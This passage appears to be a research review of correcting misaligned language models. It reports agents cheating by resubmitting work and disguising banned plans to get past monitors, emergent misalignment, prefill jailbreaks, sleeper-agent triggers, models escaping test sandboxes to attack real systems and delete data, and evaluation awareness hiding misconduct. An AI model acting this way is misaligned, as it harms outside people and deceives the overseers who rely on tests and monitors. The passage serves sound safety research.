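Using several benchmarks at once probably helped the fixes carry over to other tests. When the agents could see only one prompt injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it. On three others, the same method closed 69% of the gap on one, closed 2% on another, and widened the gap by 12% on the third. Three similar experiments on jailbreaks produced almost no average improvement on other tests. As with the blackmail scenarios, the fixes mostly improved results only on the test used to develop them.

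### Against 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to propose methods for seven of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and followed the same rules. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and their search took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

Anthropic highlights the result for deception, where six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents' best methods averaged 85% across several runs. That compares typical human ideas with the best of more than 150 attempts. In Anthropic's comparison of the best method from each side, the agents' performed only 20% better. Both used the same main technique, training the model to stick to its own honest answers under pressure. The agents' lead was larger on sycophancy, where the best human idea closed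 12% of the gap.

The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the experiment as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at leading AI companies might do better with more time and stronger incentives. The experiment gives stronger evidence that agents can test many ideas cheaply than that they have better ideas than people do. However, the agents did about as well in 30 runs that started without a human idea as in 30 that started with one.

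### Lost abilities and extra refusals

Every winning method passed the check on general ability, but the check can miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The model corrected for reward hacking also lost ten points on school maths problems. These losses may matter to users, though each was small enough to be due to chance.

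Training also led to extra refusals. In a further experiment, 12 agents spent a week on each of two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. On a similar measure of the gap closed, the best acceptable versions scored 22% for GLM and 39% for Qwen. Another version of GLM reached 48%, but the software rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. Over-refusal was a factor in 69 of GLM's 73 rejections and 84 of Qwen's 90. Reducing one kind of harm rarely made another much worse, so the main trade-off was between safety and helpfulness.

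### Correcting a stronger model

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 data sets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%.

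The result suggests that a weaker model can help correct a stronger one when an automated test can measure the fault. It doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the full training, because Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score itself, while Anthropic's training had to cover much more than ten faults.

### How the agents cheated

After each run, Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, in chunks and rated each chunk for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every suspicious transcript in full. It confirmed attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%.

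In 26 of the 39 attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case random variation gave it a better score. One agent wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts, an agent used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent disguised a banned plan to get it past the monitors. Some attempts fell into more than one group. One lucky resubmission reached the top three for its fault, but none of the 39 became a winning method.

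The true number could be higher, because an agent that doesn't write down its plan is harder to catch. Anthropic thinks the monitor found most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. The research group Arcadia Impact saw similar behaviour in its experiments, described in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. One of its agents judged that the differences between its best scores were mostly noise, and kept submitting variants to get a lucky score.

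### What "well-characterized" leaves out

A later version of the study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). It omits the word "reliably", and "well-characterized" limits the claim to faults that researchers can describe and measure automatically.

The team used a benchmark only if the target model scored below 90% on it, which excluded rare faults, such as one that appears in one conversation in a thousand. These may be the hardest faults to train away, since the formula from Huang, Chen and Dong implies that progress slows as failures become rare. New faults that nobody has yet built a test for are also excluded. Other faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make it impractical to try hundreds of methods.

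Some faults are hard to measure because people can't easily judge the model's work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research on such problems could contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Optimisation selects for work that passes review, so the remaining mistakes tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice.

Even for the ten measurable faults, benchmarks and audits only approximate what a model will do in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the corrections persist after long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

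## Removing a known bad habit and keeping it removed

Developers keep training their models after correcting them, and customers often train them further. Any of this training can bring back an old fault or introduce a new one, even if the new data look unrelated to the fault.

### From insecure code to malicious advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. On eight test questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with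 none from the original GPT-4o. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The team calls this effect emergent misalignment.

The eight questions probably exaggerate how common the behavior is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers picked them partly because they drew interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

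Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code itself. The misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only for refusals would miss the problem.

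Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They looked for its cause with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into patterns that people can often interpret. One pattern had become more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

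Their explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Further training can make flawed code more likely by making a malicious character more prominent, which also brings out that character's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Anthropic also pointed to fiction in the pre-training data when explaining blackmail in test scenarios.

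### Stopping early, or adding a little good data

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences and compared its completions with those of a copy trained on secure code. When a sentence described being betrayed by a trusted person, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code wrote that it would "track them down and confront them with a gun".

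Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned than their twins in both training runs. Three others did so in one run. For each of these seven runs, the researchers looked for the latest saved version that was not measurably worse than its twin. On average, that version had already learned 93% of the coding task, and in five of the seven runs it had learned at least 90%.

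OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers these intermediate versions. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

Betley and colleagues had seen a similar order in a 32-billion-parameter model, which began to learn the coding task before it became misaligned. But its coding skill kept improving afterwards, so they doubted that stopping training early would be a good remedy. Whether stopping early is a good remedy depends partly on how much of the new skill a developer is willing to give up.

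Stopping early didn't work when the training data were more closely related to the harm. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. No stopping point kept 90% of the skill without the misalignment. An early-stopped model that is "not measurably worse" may also have hidden damage. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

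A developer who notices emergent misalignment after training can often reverse it with little further training. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. So few examples may have been enough partly because GPT-4o had behaved well before, since the faster relearning that Huang and colleagues observed also occurs after emergent misalignment.

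The reversal was not complete. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice had largely stopped being malicious in general, but it still wrote insecure code, the habit that had led to the wider misconduct, more often than the model retrained on secure code.

Wang and colleagues also recommend checking the data used near the end of training. When they mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The internal pattern linked to malicious characters was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad, so a developer who monitored it might get a warning before ordinary tests showed misalignment.

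### Refusals that are only a few words deep

A model can pass a safety test straight after training even though the training changed very little. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training in Llama 2 and Gemma, two open-weight model families, had mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of a harmful answer is a product of two terms:

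p(harmful answer) = p(its opening) × p(the rest, given its opening)

Suppose a model starts a harmful answer 70% of the time and finishes 90% of those it starts. Its failure rate is 63%. If training cuts the first number to 0.1% and doesn't change the second, the failure rate falls to a nearly perfect-looking 0.09%, but the model still finishes a harmful answer 90% of the time if anything gets it past the start.

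To test this, the team wrote the first words of the models' answers for them. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When it had to continue from "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The finished chat model almost never gave harmful answers on its own, but it did so 42% of the time when the team started its answer with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when they supplied 40 tokens.

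Ordinary post-training does little to change what a model writes after the opening of an answer. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse from the first word almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes it there. The derivation by Huang and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, because it weights each change in a token's probability by how likely the model is to reach that point.

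Qi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. About half the time, the training text began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched abruptly to the refusal. After this training, a five-token harmful opening led to a harmful answer 2.8% of the time, down from 42%, and a 40-token opening did so 4.5% of the time, down from 57%. The model lost little of its usefulness, beating an older model in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%.

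Changing the order of the training data may also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training on preference pairs in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

### Practising recovery with PEARL

He and colleagues, who evaluate corrections by suppression, durability and lost ability, apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. Their method is Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, or PEARL, and it works as follows:

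1. The misbehaving model writes 50 answers to each training prompt, and an automatic judge keeps the bad ones.
2. The software cuts bad answers off at random points.
3. The model in training continues from two of these bad starts and also answers the original prompt from scratch, several times in each case.
4. The judge scores only the new text, and the update changes the probabilities only of tokens that the model has just written.

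PEARL compares each continuation with others from the same starting point, so training can reward a mediocre score when it is a good result for a very bad start. The researchers took the idea from older work on learning by imitation. A learner driver who has only watched someone stay in lane has never seen how to steer back into it.

They tested PEARL on two models deliberately trained to misbehave. One cheats on multiple-choice questions if the prompt contains a hint. The hint may be a line of grading code or a claim that a professor has given the answer, and it always points to a wrong option. The other was trained on the insecure code from Betley and colleagues and gives harmful answers to 29.5% of open-ended prompts, without any particular cue. When a user says they are bored, for example, it may suggest taking expired medicine.

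To correct the cheating, the researchers used 1,000 new questions with misleading hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. They compared PEARL with five other methods:

- Fine-tuning trains the model on the honest answers.
- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse to make the cheating answers less probable, a technique that researchers also use to make models forget dangerous facts.
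- Fine-tuning on recoveries starts from the same kind of bad openings as PEARL but trains on a fixed correction.
- GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that PEARL builds on, rewards right answers and penalises the planted ones.
- The last method runs GRPO after a short round of fine-tuning.

The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The cheating rate is the share of questions on which the model switches to the planted answer when a hint appears, counting only questions it gets right without the hint.

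| GPT-OSS-20B | Cheating | Right answers without a hint | Right answers with a misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 57.5% | 43.0% |
| After learning to cheat | 70.3% | 45.5% | 14.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 5.9% | 57.2% | 51.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 56.8% | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuning on recoveries | 8.4% | 56.8% | 48.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 56.1% | 50.8% |
| GRPO after fine-tuning | 7.2% | 56.0% | 48.6% |
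| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 55.4% |

Before it was trained to cheat, the model followed about a quarter of the hints, so every method except gradient ascent left it less easily misled than it was originally. PEARL also did better than fine-tuning on recoveries, so bad openings alone don't explain its advantage. Having the model practise its own continuations and receive scores for them seems to help too.

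On Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the cheating rate alone didn't show whether training had worked. Gradient ascent cut cheating to 0.6%, the lowest figure for either model, but accuracy on questions with a hint also fell, to 0.7%.

GRPO alone made Qwen3-4B worse. The model cheated on 74.8% of questions, slightly more than before, and its accuracy without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. He and colleagues think the sampled answers varied too little for the model to learn from them. Adding a short round of fine-tuning before GRPO cut cheating to 1.3%, but accuracy without hints reached only 40.8%. PEARL reached 49.7% accuracy without hints, with a cheating rate of 1.6%. It didn't need the extra round because its bad starts supplied more varied answers.

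### What came back after more training

He and his colleagues then tried to bring the habits back. In one test, they trained the corrected models on 6,000 ordinary maths and programming examples, as a developer might do to improve a model's reasoning. In another, they retrained the corrected models on the data that had caused the misbehaviour.

For GPT-OSS-20B, cheating returned as follows:

| Correction | Cheating after correction | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
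|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL has the lowest cheating rate in every column. The cheating examples widened its lead, raising its rate by about 20 percentage points and the other two methods' rates by about 30. The unrelated training roughly doubled the rate for all three, so a developer who measured only the first column would have underestimated the later rate by about half.

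PEARL had a much clearer advantage on the model that gave harmful answers to all kinds of questions. No particular cue triggered those answers, so the researchers corrected the model with 500 general questions and safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. In this comparison, GRPO and PEARL both began with a short round of fine-tuning.

| Correction | Harmful answers after correction | After 18,000 insecure-code examples |
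|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.5% | 26.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 secure-code examples | 4.6% | 16.8% |
| Fine-tuning on recoveries | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The 18,000 examples are the original 6,000 repeated three times. Training on them made the original model misbehave in more than a quarter of its answers but barely affected the model corrected with PEARL. Training on secure code, which quickly reversed the misalignment in OpenAI's experiment, gave little lasting protection here.

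PEARL had some advantages in this comparison. It generates up to three times as many practice answers as GRPO, and the model that judged its answers during training also judged them in the main test. Even when GRPO had the same number of practice answers and neither method began with fine-tuning, about 12 of GRPO's 800 test answers were harmful after the insecure-code training, compared with one of PEARL's. Three other judge models also rated PEARL's answers the least harmful.

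In one setting, the correction from ordinary fine-tuning lasted longer than the correction from PEARL. After training on 500 examples of cheating, both corrected versions of Qwen3-4B had cheating rates of about 7.5%, but after 2,000, the fine-tuned version cheated much less than the PEARL version. He et al. suggest that fine-tuning has an advantage when a habit depends on a known cue, because its training examples can target that cue directly.

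It is still unclear how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein found that GPT-OSS-20B behaved somewhat better after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, but He and colleagues used insecure code to make the same model misbehave. The two teams asked different questions, and He and colleagues also trained in smaller batches, so their model was updated more than four times as often in each pass through the data. That would fit Schreiber and Goldstein's view that overtraining causes the problem.

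### Why models drift back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains relapse by the amount of data behind each behaviour. It treats a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. A model has limited capacity, and the largest data sets get most of it. In the paper's theorem, adding a little new data worsens the model's fit to each older data set roughly in inverse proportion to that older set's size. If the pre-training data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

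The theorem describes a model that learns from all the data together, but developers train in stages, so the experiments are more informative. The team fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers behaved better at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. In further tests, larger models and models with more pre-training also declined faster at first.

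These results suggest that a stronger correction leads to a stronger relapse. PEARL is a counterexample, since it suppressed harmful answers the most and for the longest. Adding more examples of the same kind may therefore make a correction more fragile, while training the model to recover can make it last longer.

The results do fit the idea of drift when He and colleagues trained their models on unrelated maths and code, if models drift back towards their state before the researchers taught them to misbehave. GPT-OSS-20B originally followed 26.1% of the hints, and its corrected versions rose towards that rate. It originally gave harmful answers only about 1.5% of the time, and the rate for the version corrected by fine-tuning fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. Cheating fell from 74.8% to 5.2% in the Qwen3-4B model that GRPO had failed to correct, though nothing in the new data targeted cheating.

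These are only a few cases, and He and colleagues don't interpret them this way. But if the pattern holds, a bad habit acquired late in training may fade as easily as a late correction does. Faults already present in the base model, such as being swayed by a professor's wrong answer, would be the most likely to return.

### Fine-tuning for harmless purposes

Many companies fine-tune a deployed model on their own data, for example to summarise conversations or write database queries. This can make the model less safe even if the data contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues measured how often two chat models gave harmful answers to 330 harmful requests before and after such fine-tuning. They also tested a version that penalises changes to the probabilities of an answer's first five tokens, much like a KL penalty concentrated on the opening.

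| Harmless training data | Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning | Llama 2, opening protected | Gemma 1.1, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | – | 1.8% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

Llama 2 lost much of its safety on two of the three tasks, while Gemma hardly changed, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another. Protecting the opening prevented most of the damage and usually lowered task performance only slightly, but on school maths Llama 2 solved 37.4% of the problems instead of 41.7%.

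These are old models, but later studies found similar effects. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Matthew Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after only five to ten steps of training on harmless answers written by people. The 2026 study of clinical AI also found more safety violations after fine-tuning, and He and colleagues saw cheating double after training on maths and code. These studies measure different faults, so their figures can't be combined to estimate a typical effect.

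A customer who checks only the quality of the summaries will miss this kind of damage, because the model may summarize very well despite it. Repeating the original safety tests after each round of fine-tuning would catch some of it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can also protect the opening tokens in every customer's training run, but it can't do this for people who download the weights and train the model themselves.

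### Habits with a hidden trigger

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they were trying to remove. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, examined a harder case. They trained models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so such a model could pass every ordinary test. The behaviour persisted through later safety training. Betley and colleagues have since produced emergent misalignment that also appears only with a trigger, such as a specific word in the user's message.

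Training can do little about a trigger that never appears in the training prompts. He and colleagues knew all the kinds of hint that set off the cheating and used the same kinds in both the corrective training and the test, so their results don't show what would happen if a developer had found only some of them. PEARL also needs examples of the misbehaviour to use as bad starts, so it can only train a model to recover from failures that someone has already produced. He and colleagues warn that the method could also be used to make harmful behaviour harder to detect or remove.

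## Retraining after the Claude Mythos 5 incidents

Developers can train a fault out of a model only once they know about it. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that several Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security tests. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misconduct this serious. Anthropic then changed how it runs security tests and how it trains its models. Newer Claude models have behaved much better in simulations of the incidents, but they also suspect more often that they are in a test, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

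### Security tests that reached real systems

To measure how well a new model can break into computer systems, Anthropic has it attack a fictional company in a closed environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which a model reached the open internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic had also turned off the cyber safeguards its released models have, as is standard in such tests. In August it found a fourth case, from January. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

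The incidents involved four models: Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model. Mythos 5 published malicious software and got into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name, and downloaded and deleted its users' data.

On 28 July, staff at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) discovered a separate incident when they noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. This time the testers had deliberately turned on internet access, and the cyber safeguards were again off. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code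 to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure him to accept it. UK AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted.

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) names two faults in the models themselves. One is motivated reasoning (which the company later called biased reasoning), in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

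In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September after testing how Mythos 5 had concluded that it was in a simulation. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1% of its steps.

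Mythos 5 also sometimes went ahead even when it wrote that the target might be real. In one replay, stronger evidence raised the share of runs in which it wrote this from about 11% to 88%, yet it still went ahead about 45% of the time. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it in 90% of replays when given immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when given three steps earlier.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found a similar gap when they replayed the British incident with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, all indicating that the software's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK"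 stopped most attacks, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

This is a problem for a developer who relies on training, because the model had apparently learned the right answer to the question but did not apply it during a long task. The faults also differed between models. Opus 4.7 often acknowledged that its target was real but assumed that it had permission. A clear notice that access was forbidden stopped it, but more evidence that the company was real did not.

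### Closing the connection and watching the runs

Anthropic's quickest responses were constraints outside the model. It paused external security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It now asks its partners to cut test environments off from the internet by default, check them before each test, and confirm that the task has a solution. Prompts must state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet can turn out to be false. A new monitor blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the run, and alerts a person.

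UK AISI also paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought all the incidents had lacked monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

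Some monitors would have helped much more than others. When Anthropic ran several over the transcripts of its own incidents, the new blocking monitor reliably caught the misconduct. An existing monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A monitor that reads a model's explanations can therefore end up with the same bias as the model. Blocking internet access avoids this problem, although OpenAI's agents showed in the same month that a model may find a flaw in the software that isolates it.

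### What changed in training

Anthropic changed how it trained later models rather than repairing Mythos 5 with further training, and much of this work had begun before July. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which had learned to exploit its scoring. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning exercises for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the exercises for faults, such as being impossible to pass without cheating, and withheld those exercises until staff had fixed them.

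To test the effects of faulty exercises, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 exercises that were open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's production models never did. Faulty exercises can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but the experiment doesn't establish that they caused the Mythos 5 incidents. The company also found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training attempts. If the rewards had encouraged this habit, the rate should have risen during training, but it didn't, and the company couldn't identify a single cause.

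Anthropic probably made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out early versions of exercises that teach a model to respect limits. In one type of exercise, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting that it has failed. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and another without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it, a decision it now considers a mistake.

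A later experiment supports that view. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved halfway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a broader set of these exercises. It then graded biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 60 simulated runs of each version. The average was 5.2 for the halfway copy, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with more exercises. The rest of Mythos 5's original training, which mostly served other purposes, lowered the score by about one point, and the additional exercises seem to have lowered it by slightly more than another point.

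### From 39% to 3%

The improvement across released models looks much larger. Anthropic tests models in a sandbox that it has deliberately weakened and counts how often they use credentials or files from outside it. According to a November 2026 Help Net Security report, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The fall from 39% is far too large to be chance, but the difference between the two newer models means little, since confirming a gap that small would take more than 100,000 scenarios per model.

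Simulations of the incidents point the same way:

| What the test counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any severely harmful action in a security exercise (Anthropic) | 82% | 31% | 33% | – |
| Attempts to leave a sandbox during other technical work (Anthropic) | 59% | 15% | 0% | – |
| An attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) | 60% | 1% | 0.3% | 0% |

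But nobody can attribute the whole fall to one change, because successive models differ in ability, in the exercises they trained on and in how their developer rewarded persistence. The fall also starts from Mythos 5, which behaved unusually badly. In the security exercise, the older Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs, fewer than either Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. On that test, the newer models had mostly returned to the range of their predecessors. The sandbox test gives better evidence of progress, because Opus 4.6 tried to leave in 56% of runs.

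The experiment that started from a shared copy of Mythos 5 avoids most of these problems. Its result is correspondingly more modest, and it measured biased reasoning rather than how often the model attacked anyone.

### When the model suspects a test

All these figures come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may decide that an attack would hurt nobody, and so attack more often than it would if real people were at risk. Evaluation awareness, the suspicion that its own conduct is being tested, can have the opposite effect and make it behave unusually well.

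Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less. The team concluded that it couldn't confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment.

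UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a later test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model did not necessarily believe it was being evaluated in all of those cases.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of scenarios that a model recognises as tests. Its measured rate of misconduct is then

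a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose that two models both misbehave in 1.6% of the tests they recognise and 40% of those they don't. If the older model recognises 2% of tests and the newer one recognises 96%, they will misbehave in 39% and 3.1% of all tests, respectively. These rates match the published results for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, even though the two hypothetical models behave identically in every situation they take to be real.

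The 1.6% and 40% are invented, and the recognition rates and sandbox results come from different tests, so this is not an estimate. A newer model that misbehaves about 3% of the time whether or not it suspects a test would also score about 3%. The published rates alone therefore don't show whether a model has improved tenfold or not at all.

### The anti-scheming experiment

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had already run experiments on this problem. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tried to stop models from acting covertly, for example by hiding or distorting information a user would want. They gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a short set of principles against deception and trained the models to reason about these principles before acting.

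The team then tested the models in more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, although some serious failures remained.

The models' written reasoning often included the possibility that they were being tested. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning and let the models continue from there. Covert actions became rarer when the edited reasoning included recognition of a test and more common when it didn't. Recognising a test was therefore one of the causes of good behaviour, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the fall in covert actions after training.

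That does not show that recognising tests accounted for the whole fall. The models had already recognised some tests before the training, so recognition can explain the fall only to the extent that the training made it more frequent or more influential. The study also covers older models and milder misconduct than those in the 2026 incidents.

### Better conduct or better guesses

Several findings suggest that much of Claude's improvement is real. The impossible-task exercises reward almost exactly what Mythos 5 failed to do, and adding them reduced biased reasoning in models that shared most of their training. Biased reasoning had also fallen in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic began tracking it closely, so it can't have tuned those models to its new test.

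The models' stated reasons also changed. When Mythos 5 failed to complete an attack in the British simulations, it mostly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model may give such reasons because it suspects it is being tested, but the newer models at least identify the right objection.

Replays of the real incidents are useful because most of their text came from real systems, not from a simulator. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it declined to take the next step in about 23% of replays, compared with 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. However, at a decision point from the research model's incident, Opus 5 almost never held back. At the point where the research model had recognised a real company and backed away, Mythos 5.1 backed away in only about 14% of replays, the best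 result of any model.

The case for recognition rests partly on the gap between what models answer and what they do. In replays of the British incident, all but one of the seven models tested, Opus 5.5, often attacked, even though they answered, when asked about the same notes, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues read Opus 5.5's reasoning and thought its improvement might come partly from suspecting an alignment test. That suspicion could act like the timely reminder that stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays, and it might not arise during a long job for a real customer.

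Both explanations could be true. Training on many exercises about limits may teach a model both to respect limits and to recognize situations where developers test this. The practical question is how often the newer models misbehave when they don't suspect a test.

### Evidence that would separate the two

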